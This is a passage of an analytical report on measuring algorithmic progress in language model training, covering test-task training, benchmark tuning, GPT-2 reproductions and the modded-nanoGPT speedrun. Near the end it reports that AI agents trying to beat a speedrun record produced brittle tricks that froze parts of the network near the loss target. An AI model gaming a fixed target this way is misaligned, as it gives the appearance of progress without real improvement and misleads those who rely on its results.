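*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the practice of training a model on the kind of task in a test, but not on the test itself, which is milder than leaking test questions. A developer can do this by including instruction data in pre-training, rewriting text as questions and answers, or choosing a corpus by its benchmark results.

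Li and colleagues removed from DCLM-Baseline the passages that overlapped with MMLU questions and retrained, and the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. Leaked questions therefore don't explain the score. But the classifier that selected the corpus was trained on examples of instructions and answers, and on popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply, so it favoured text that resembles the test's format.

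Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

A = α max(0, ln C − c_e) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise when ln C passes c_e, and α is the rise per unit of ln C after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

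They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and fitted the equation again. For multiple-choice tests, they used about 100,000 examples (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. In the table, a "cloze" test compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options.

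| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' lead nearly disappears on every test. The ARC and HellaSwag results are the most convincing, because the questions stay the same and only the format changes. The newer models do no better on the cloze versions but lead by more than 11 points when the options are listed. On a cloze version of MMLU, they lead by only 0.8 points. They seem to be better at answering multiple-choice questions but to have little additional knowledge.

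A rough slope converts the MMLU lead to compute. Older models start to beat guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 2 7B used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and scores 45.8 in Li and colleagues' table, about 21 points above chance, so the slope is about 11 points per unit of ln C. A lead of 7.3 points is then equivalent to 1.9 times the compute, and a lead of 0.5 points to about 1.05 times. A compute equivalent based on MMLU would thus make newer base models look nearly twice as efficient because of practice on multiple-choice data, though three passes over that data take less than 0.01 per cent of Llama 2 7B's training compute.

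The GSM8K result is weaker evidence, because 600,000 worked problems could teach both mathematics and the format. If newer corpora contain better mathematical text, fine-tuning could give the older models the same knowledge and hide a real improvement. No cloze test was available to separate the two effects.

Training recipes can also have improved even when models score equally at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on far more tokens per parameter, which should make it the weaker model. To reach the same loss at Llama 3 8B's token ratio, Llama 2's recipe would need about twice the compute by DeepMind's law and about six times by the refitted law. Some gain in efficiency therefore remains after the adjustment.

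### What test practice does to the slope

Training on task data changes the slope of the curve as well as its height. As the older models were trained on more task data, the compute at which they began to beat guessing on MMLU fell from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A straight line in log compute also fit the results better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. The second equation of the index assumes such a line, so it should work better on models that have all had similar training on the task.

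Fine-tuning on the test task could make the conversion work for Pythia, where it failed because every model in the family scores near chance on MMLU. Once fine-tuned, the Pythia models follow much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

Practice on the test task might also help explain Llama 3.1's low slope. Meta chose the data for Llama 3 partly through benchmark experiments, which should raise the scores of small models that would otherwise be near chance. If practice moved the start of the MMLU curve as above but didn't change the score of a model with Llama 2 70B's compute, the slope would fall by about 43 per cent. Llama 3.1's published slope is 37 per cent below the average for LLaMA and Llama 2. The match is suggestive at best, because the first figure is for MMLU alone and the index combines many benchmarks.

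*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) supports the idea that shared practice makes compute easier to infer from scores. Base models with more compute sometimes score lower, whereas the best attainable score among post-trained models rises much more steadily with compute. However, a typical model may score well below the best attainable score for its compute.

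Most of the recent models in the ECI have had extensive post-training, so they probably differ less in how much they trained on the test task than the 56 base models did. Such training should matter more in comparisons with older base models such as LLaMA and Llama 2, which also supply two of the three slopes on which the usual k is based.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading laboratories had published a result on it. They made two separate estimates of each model's capability, one from nine such benchmarks and one from ten that the laboratories had not reported. To put the two sets of scores on one scale, they used a shared benchmark, which they changed in each repetition.

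On average, the models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks at random to see whether chance could explain the gap. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark, so the difference was not statistically significant.

But 0.12 units corresponds to about twice the compute at k = 0.168, since exp(0.12/0.168) ≈ 2, and to about 2.7 times at the slope of Llama 3.1. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss an effect of this size. Judging by the p-values, and assuming the random gaps are roughly normally distributed, a gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant, which corresponds to 3 to 4.5 times the compute at k = 0.168.

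The check also left out the benchmarks where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the problem. To make the two groups similarly difficult, Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which excludes MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer reported tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench Verified, involve different tasks, so a clean result on them is weak evidence about multiple-choice practice.

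Training on the test task can also raise scores on benchmarks that a developer does not report. A developer that trains heavily on programming problems will probably improve on every programming test, whether or not it publishes the score. Scores on reported and unreported benchmarks then rise together, and the gap between them stays small.

The design also averages over all models, which can hide whether some have trained more for the reported benchmarks than others. Unequal training of this kind distorts compute equivalents, because they depend only on differences between models. An equal gain for every model wouldn't distort them, because the fit would rate the reported benchmarks as easier and leave the capability scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues' data could support a more direct test of whether the gap between the two groups of benchmarks is larger for newer models than for older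 ones, or for some developers than for others.

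## Older models reproduced with newer methods

Reproducing an old model's result with current methods directly measures the combined effect of all the changes in a training recipe. An index score also reflects all of these changes, whereas an ablation isolates one. Researchers train a new model until it matches that result, then divide the old model's training compute by the new model's. Because the two models have equal scores, this ratio doesn't depend on the slope k, so it can be used to check annual rates that do.

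### AlexNet and the choice of target

Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this design to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and later networks from open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to do the same, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

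Small choices about training affect the measured compute saving. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have cut the measured saving from 44-fold to 30-fold. Smoothing the newer networks' learning-rate schedules often raised their measured efficiency 2-fold to 4-fold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

Epoch AI objects that the answer depends on the benchmark and threshold. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer methods look unimportant, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. It finds that the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold between easy and hard thresholds. On a capability index, the threshold is irrelevant only if the old and new recipes produce parallel lines when score is plotted against log compute.

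An old target doesn't always produce a slow rate, however. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years, compared with 44-fold over seven years for AlexNet. They still think their method underestimates progress, because it starts counting only after somebody has achieved the target and so leaves out the breakthroughs that made AlexNet possible.

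### Two reproductions of GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, suits this design because its weights are public, so anyone can run new benchmarks on it. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has reproduced it with two successive programs.

The first, llm.c, stayed close to the original architecture. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes training the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens using eight Nvidia A100 chips. Later that year, Karpathy reproduced the full model (about 1.5 billion parameters) in 24 hours on eight H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

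The llm.c runs matched GPT-2 on one benchmark, the commonsense test HellaSwag. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025), suzyahyah matched the small GPT-2 on HellaSwag but not on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, or in predicting Wikipedia text. A saving measured on HellaSwag alone could partly reflect training data that suits that test.

Karpathy's second program, *nanochat* (2025), has a broader target. Its leaderboard tracks the time needed to beat GPT-2 on CORE, the 22-task average from DataComp-LM. OpenAI's original weights score 0.256525, or 25.7 on the 100-point scale. Because CORE is a small composite index, this comparison is unusually close to the one needed to convert capability-index scores into training compute.

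| Run | Hardware and time | Cost | Estimated FLOP | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 devices, 168 hours | $43,000 | 0.9–4.5 × 10²¹ | |
| llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 | about 2.7 × 10²⁰ | HellaSwag |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | 2.6–4.8 × 10¹⁹ | CORE |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 8 H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 | 1.7–4.0 × 10¹⁹ | CORE |

The FLOP figures are this report's own calculations. The March run scored 0.2571, only just above the target, but the narrow margin matters little because, at the slope found for the C4 corpus, a full point on the 100-point scale is equivalent to about 1.35 times the compute. *Nanochat*, a codebase guide by programmerraja, lists a later run that took 1.65 hours and scored 0.2626, but the March run is better documented.

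### Estimating the compute

The original run is the main source of uncertainty, because OpenAI did not publish how many passes GPT-2's training made through its text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate, which starts from a 40-gigabyte dataset of about 10.7 billion tokens. Epoch AI considers 12 passes the most credible single number and puts the mean of its estimates at about 20. The 6ND rule converts these to 1.2 × 10²¹ and 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Karpathy's figure of 100 billion total tokens gives 9 × 10²⁰.

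Estimating compute from chip time gives a higher figure. A TPU v3 device, Google's AI hardware of the period, could perform about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 32 of them could perform at most 8.1 × 10²¹ in a week. At the 30 to 55 per cent utilisation typical of large training runs, they would perform 2.4 to 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI probably achieved lower utilisation, since 12 passes over the training data would imply only 14 per cent. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, also found too little information to tell whether OpenAI trained GPT-2 for unusually long.

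For nanochat's March run, the same utilisation range gives 1.7 to 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The true figure could be somewhat higher because some of the arithmetic runs at 8-bit precision, which is faster. The *nanochat* documentation gives 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but this may describe an earlier model, since it also says the script trains a 20-layer model for about $100. The documentation's figure serves as the upper limit here.

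Assuming GPT-2 was trained for 12 passes over its data and nanochat ran at 40 per cent utilisation, nanochat used about 50 times less compute. Across the full range of assumptions, the reduction is about 22-fold to 260-fold, or 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year.

### Cheaper hardware and better recipes

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's own summary of the January run, a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The March run brings the fall in cost to nearly 900-fold. On the central estimates, this splits into three factors:

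- a 6.3-fold fall in the price of the chips' maximum computing capacity
- a 2.8-fold improvement in how much of that capacity training uses
- a 50-fold reduction in the operations needed

Only the last factor belongs in a compute equivalent. The sizes of the last two factors depend on how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data, but their product, about 140, depends only on chip time.

Gundlach makes a similar split for llm.c and gets a larger hardware gain, about 11-fold. That calculation uses 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which is twice its ordinary 16-bit maximum. Using the ordinary maximum, the hardware gain is 5.5-fold, and the remaining saving, attributed to better utilisation, roughly doubles from about 2-fold to between 4-fold and 5-fold. In estimating GPT-2's compute, Gundlach rejects 20 passes because it would imply that utilisation got worse, but it doesn't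 with the corrected hardware figure. Twenty passes would raise nanochat's saving from 50-fold to about 80-fold.

Better data probably explain much of the 50-fold difference in compute. Li and colleagues also scored their DataComp-LM models on CORE, so the C4 slope gives an estimate of the compute needed to match GPT-2 with each corpus. A model would need about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if trained on C4, which is about as old as GPT-2, and about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if trained on DCLM-Baseline. By these estimates, a factor of 2.7 comes from differences between GPT-2's training and a 2024 recipe using old text, 9.3 from the better corpus, and about 2 from nanochat's other advantages. The split is rough because the DCLM-Baseline estimate extends the fitted line to a fifth of the compute in the smallest run used to fit it.

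A more direct example comes from March, when nanochat switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset and the leaderboard record fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The model's text-prediction error also fell by about 4 per cent, though its CORE score went down slightly. If the validation text changed with the dataset, the lower error may only mean that the new text is easier to predict.

### Predicted and measured savings

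If the compute needed for a given performance falls 3-fold a year, seven years of progress should cut the compute for GPT-2's performance about 2,200-fold. At 6-fold a year, the main estimate from the ECI, the cut should be about 280,000-fold. The measured saving was 50-fold, which makes these predictions too high by factors of about 44 and 5,600. Allowing for the uncertainty in both runs, the factors range from 8 to 100 and from 1,100 to 12,000, so both rates predict far too large a saving.

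Uncertainty about the original run's compute can't explain this. For the saving to be 2,200-fold, GPT-2's training would have to have used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, six times the most its chips could have done in a week. Even the dollar cost, which also reflects cheaper hardware, has fallen by much less than 2,200-fold.

The 3-fold annual rate is less clearly wrong than the error factor of 44 suggests, because a modest error in an annual rate becomes large after seven years of compounding. The rate comes from the 2024 study of text-prediction loss by Ho and colleagues, whose interval for the halving time extends to 14 months. A 14-month halving time predicts a 64-fold saving over seven years. The measured 50-fold saving is just outside this slow end of the interval, and much of the measured range is inside the interval.

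Post-training better explains the error from the 6-fold rate. The ECI trend includes reasoning models, while nanochat's leaderboard compares models after pretraining only. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years apart, which implies a 74-fold saving at 6-fold a year. If reasoning supplied a one-off tenfold gain, as Ho and Berg estimated, the remaining saving is about 7.4-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. Over seven years, that rate predicts a saving of about 340-fold and reduces the error factor from 5,600 to about 7. The tenfold figure is uncertain, but the correction is in the right direction and large enough to matter.

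Faster progress in recent years could explain some of the difference, but not all of it. A 74-fold saving in the ECI's period alone is more than the central estimate for all seven years. The savings in the reproductions also seem to accelerate, from about 4-fold between 2019 and llm.c to about 12-fold between llm.c and nanochat. This is weak evidence of when progress happened, because llm.c deliberately kept old methods that nanochat replaced, and the two had different targets.

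Newer methods could well save more compute at large budgets, but a reproduction of GPT-2 can't be used to measure how much. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs, the largest known scale-dependent gain. Under DeepMind's scaling law, rebalancing GPT-2's parameters and tokens would save only about 2 per cent of its compute, while doing the same for GPT-3 would cut its compute roughly threefold.

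An easy target could also make the measured saving too small, for the reason in Epoch AI's objection. Tuning probably makes it too large. OpenAI didn't design GPT-2 to reach a CORE score of 25.7 with as little compute as possible, but nanochat's contributors have that goal and have been able to choose the dataset, model size and stopping point to meet it.

Combining the reproduction's annual saving of 1.75-fold with the ECI's growth rates for scores and compute gives a slope, k, of about 0.28 capability units. With that slope, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 would be equivalent to about 43 times the compute instead of 520. This isn't a good estimate of k for current models, because the saving comes from small base models over seven years, while the growth rates come from leading models over about two years.

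### A log of single improvements

The modded-nanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan founded in 2024, shows how savings in training time accumulate. Contributors compete to train a model fastest on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 on text from the FineWeb corpus, according to Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*. The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. The training data stay fixed, so the gains come from other parts of the training recipe and from faster software.

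METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified 77 speedrun records up to March 2026 by the origin of their techniques (METR, 2026). Together, the records cut training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun a factor of 1.6.

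Fewer training tokens account for most of the gain. In September 2024 the program needed 5 billion tokens, down from the original 10 billion, according to a description preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*. By the time the record was about three minutes, it needed 0.73 billion. Time had fallen 15-fold and tokens nearly 14-fold. By the 6ND rule, utilisation was about 35 per cent at the start and 38 per cent by then, so the savings in time and FLOP were almost the same.

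Gundlach reaches the same conclusion for the whole competition, using AI tools to estimate each record's tokens and operations. Software and other improvements that save time without saving FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1, partly because the starting point, llm.c, was already highly optimised.

The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer since used in much larger models, including Kimi K2. It reaches the target with fewer tokens, which reduces FLOP. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes another change that makes each training step more useful. FineWeb documents can be as long as 70,000 tokens, so one document could fill over a quarter of a step. Using only the first 2,048 tokens of many documents gives a more varied sample. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, saved time but not operations, as did later records that combined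 separate calculations or rearranged memory access.

Not all of these savings would carry over to other models. A fixed target encourages tricks that work only near it. METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve a speedrun record, and some of their solutions stopped updating parts of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the goal. The speedrun's maintainer said he would reject such changes as brittle. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger in the smaller model, and reports that Jordan thinks some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. This may be why the speedrun's total gain exceeds Byrnes's guess that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps 10-fold since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself.

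The speedrun's dates are a poor guide to the annual rate because the early records mostly added methods that other researchers had developed since 2019. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, close to the ECI estimate. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain is only 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach includes a rough tenfold gain for data and gets about 2.2-fold a year, at the top of the range from nanochat. The tenfold figure relies on HellaSwag results and on GPT-2's uncertain token count.

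### Whether returns are diminishing

A constant annual rate would predict poorly if each further saving took more work than the last. The speedrun gives mixed evidence on this. METR estimates that contributors spent about 1,650 hours on 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, which is about $250,000 of labour at $150 an hour. The cost of each 1 per cent improvement rose from about $200 before about record 19, in January 2025, to about $2,500 since then.

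That jump came when there was little left to borrow easily from other people's papers and software. Much of the work behind the early records had gone into those sources, and the estimate doesn't count it. Since record 19, the time has fallen by another 57 per cent, with no single record contributing more than 8 per cent. The cost of each 1 per cent reduction has stayed roughly stable. This surprised METR, which expected the cost to rise as improvements accumulated.

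METR frames that expectation with a model of research and development from Jones (1995):

(dA/dt)/A = R A^(−β)

where A is training efficiency, R is research effort and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If β were 1, each doubling of A would double the effort needed for the next 1 per cent. The roughly constant cost while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 suggests that β was close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a much wider one.

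There is little evidence on effort. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the hours of work behind every record. The model's total was about 37 per cent lower than the contributors' own figures, and its estimates for individual records matched theirs only weakly. The contributors said that experience and better tools had made them faster, but that the remaining ideas had become harder to find. The effort required may therefore have stayed stable because rising skill offset the shrinking supply of ideas, and this balance may not last.

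### Larger models

A limited search found no comparable public reproduction of a GPT-3-class model. Willison quotes Karpathy's estimate that a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model would cost about $2,000 to train, but this was a projection for the smallest models in the family. The gpt-oss-20b comparison differs because it holds compute fixed and lets performance rise.

Reproducing the full GPT-3 need not be expensive. Repeating its 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP at nanochat's hardware prices and 40 per cent utilisation would cost about $670,000. If the compute needed has fallen 1.75-fold a year since 2020, a modern recipe should need about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or $23,000. If it has fallen 3-fold a year, the recipe should need 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than $1,000. These predictions are 25-fold apart, so even a rough result could favour one of them. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so researchers would have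 to use its published benchmark results as the target and reproduce the original test conditions closely.
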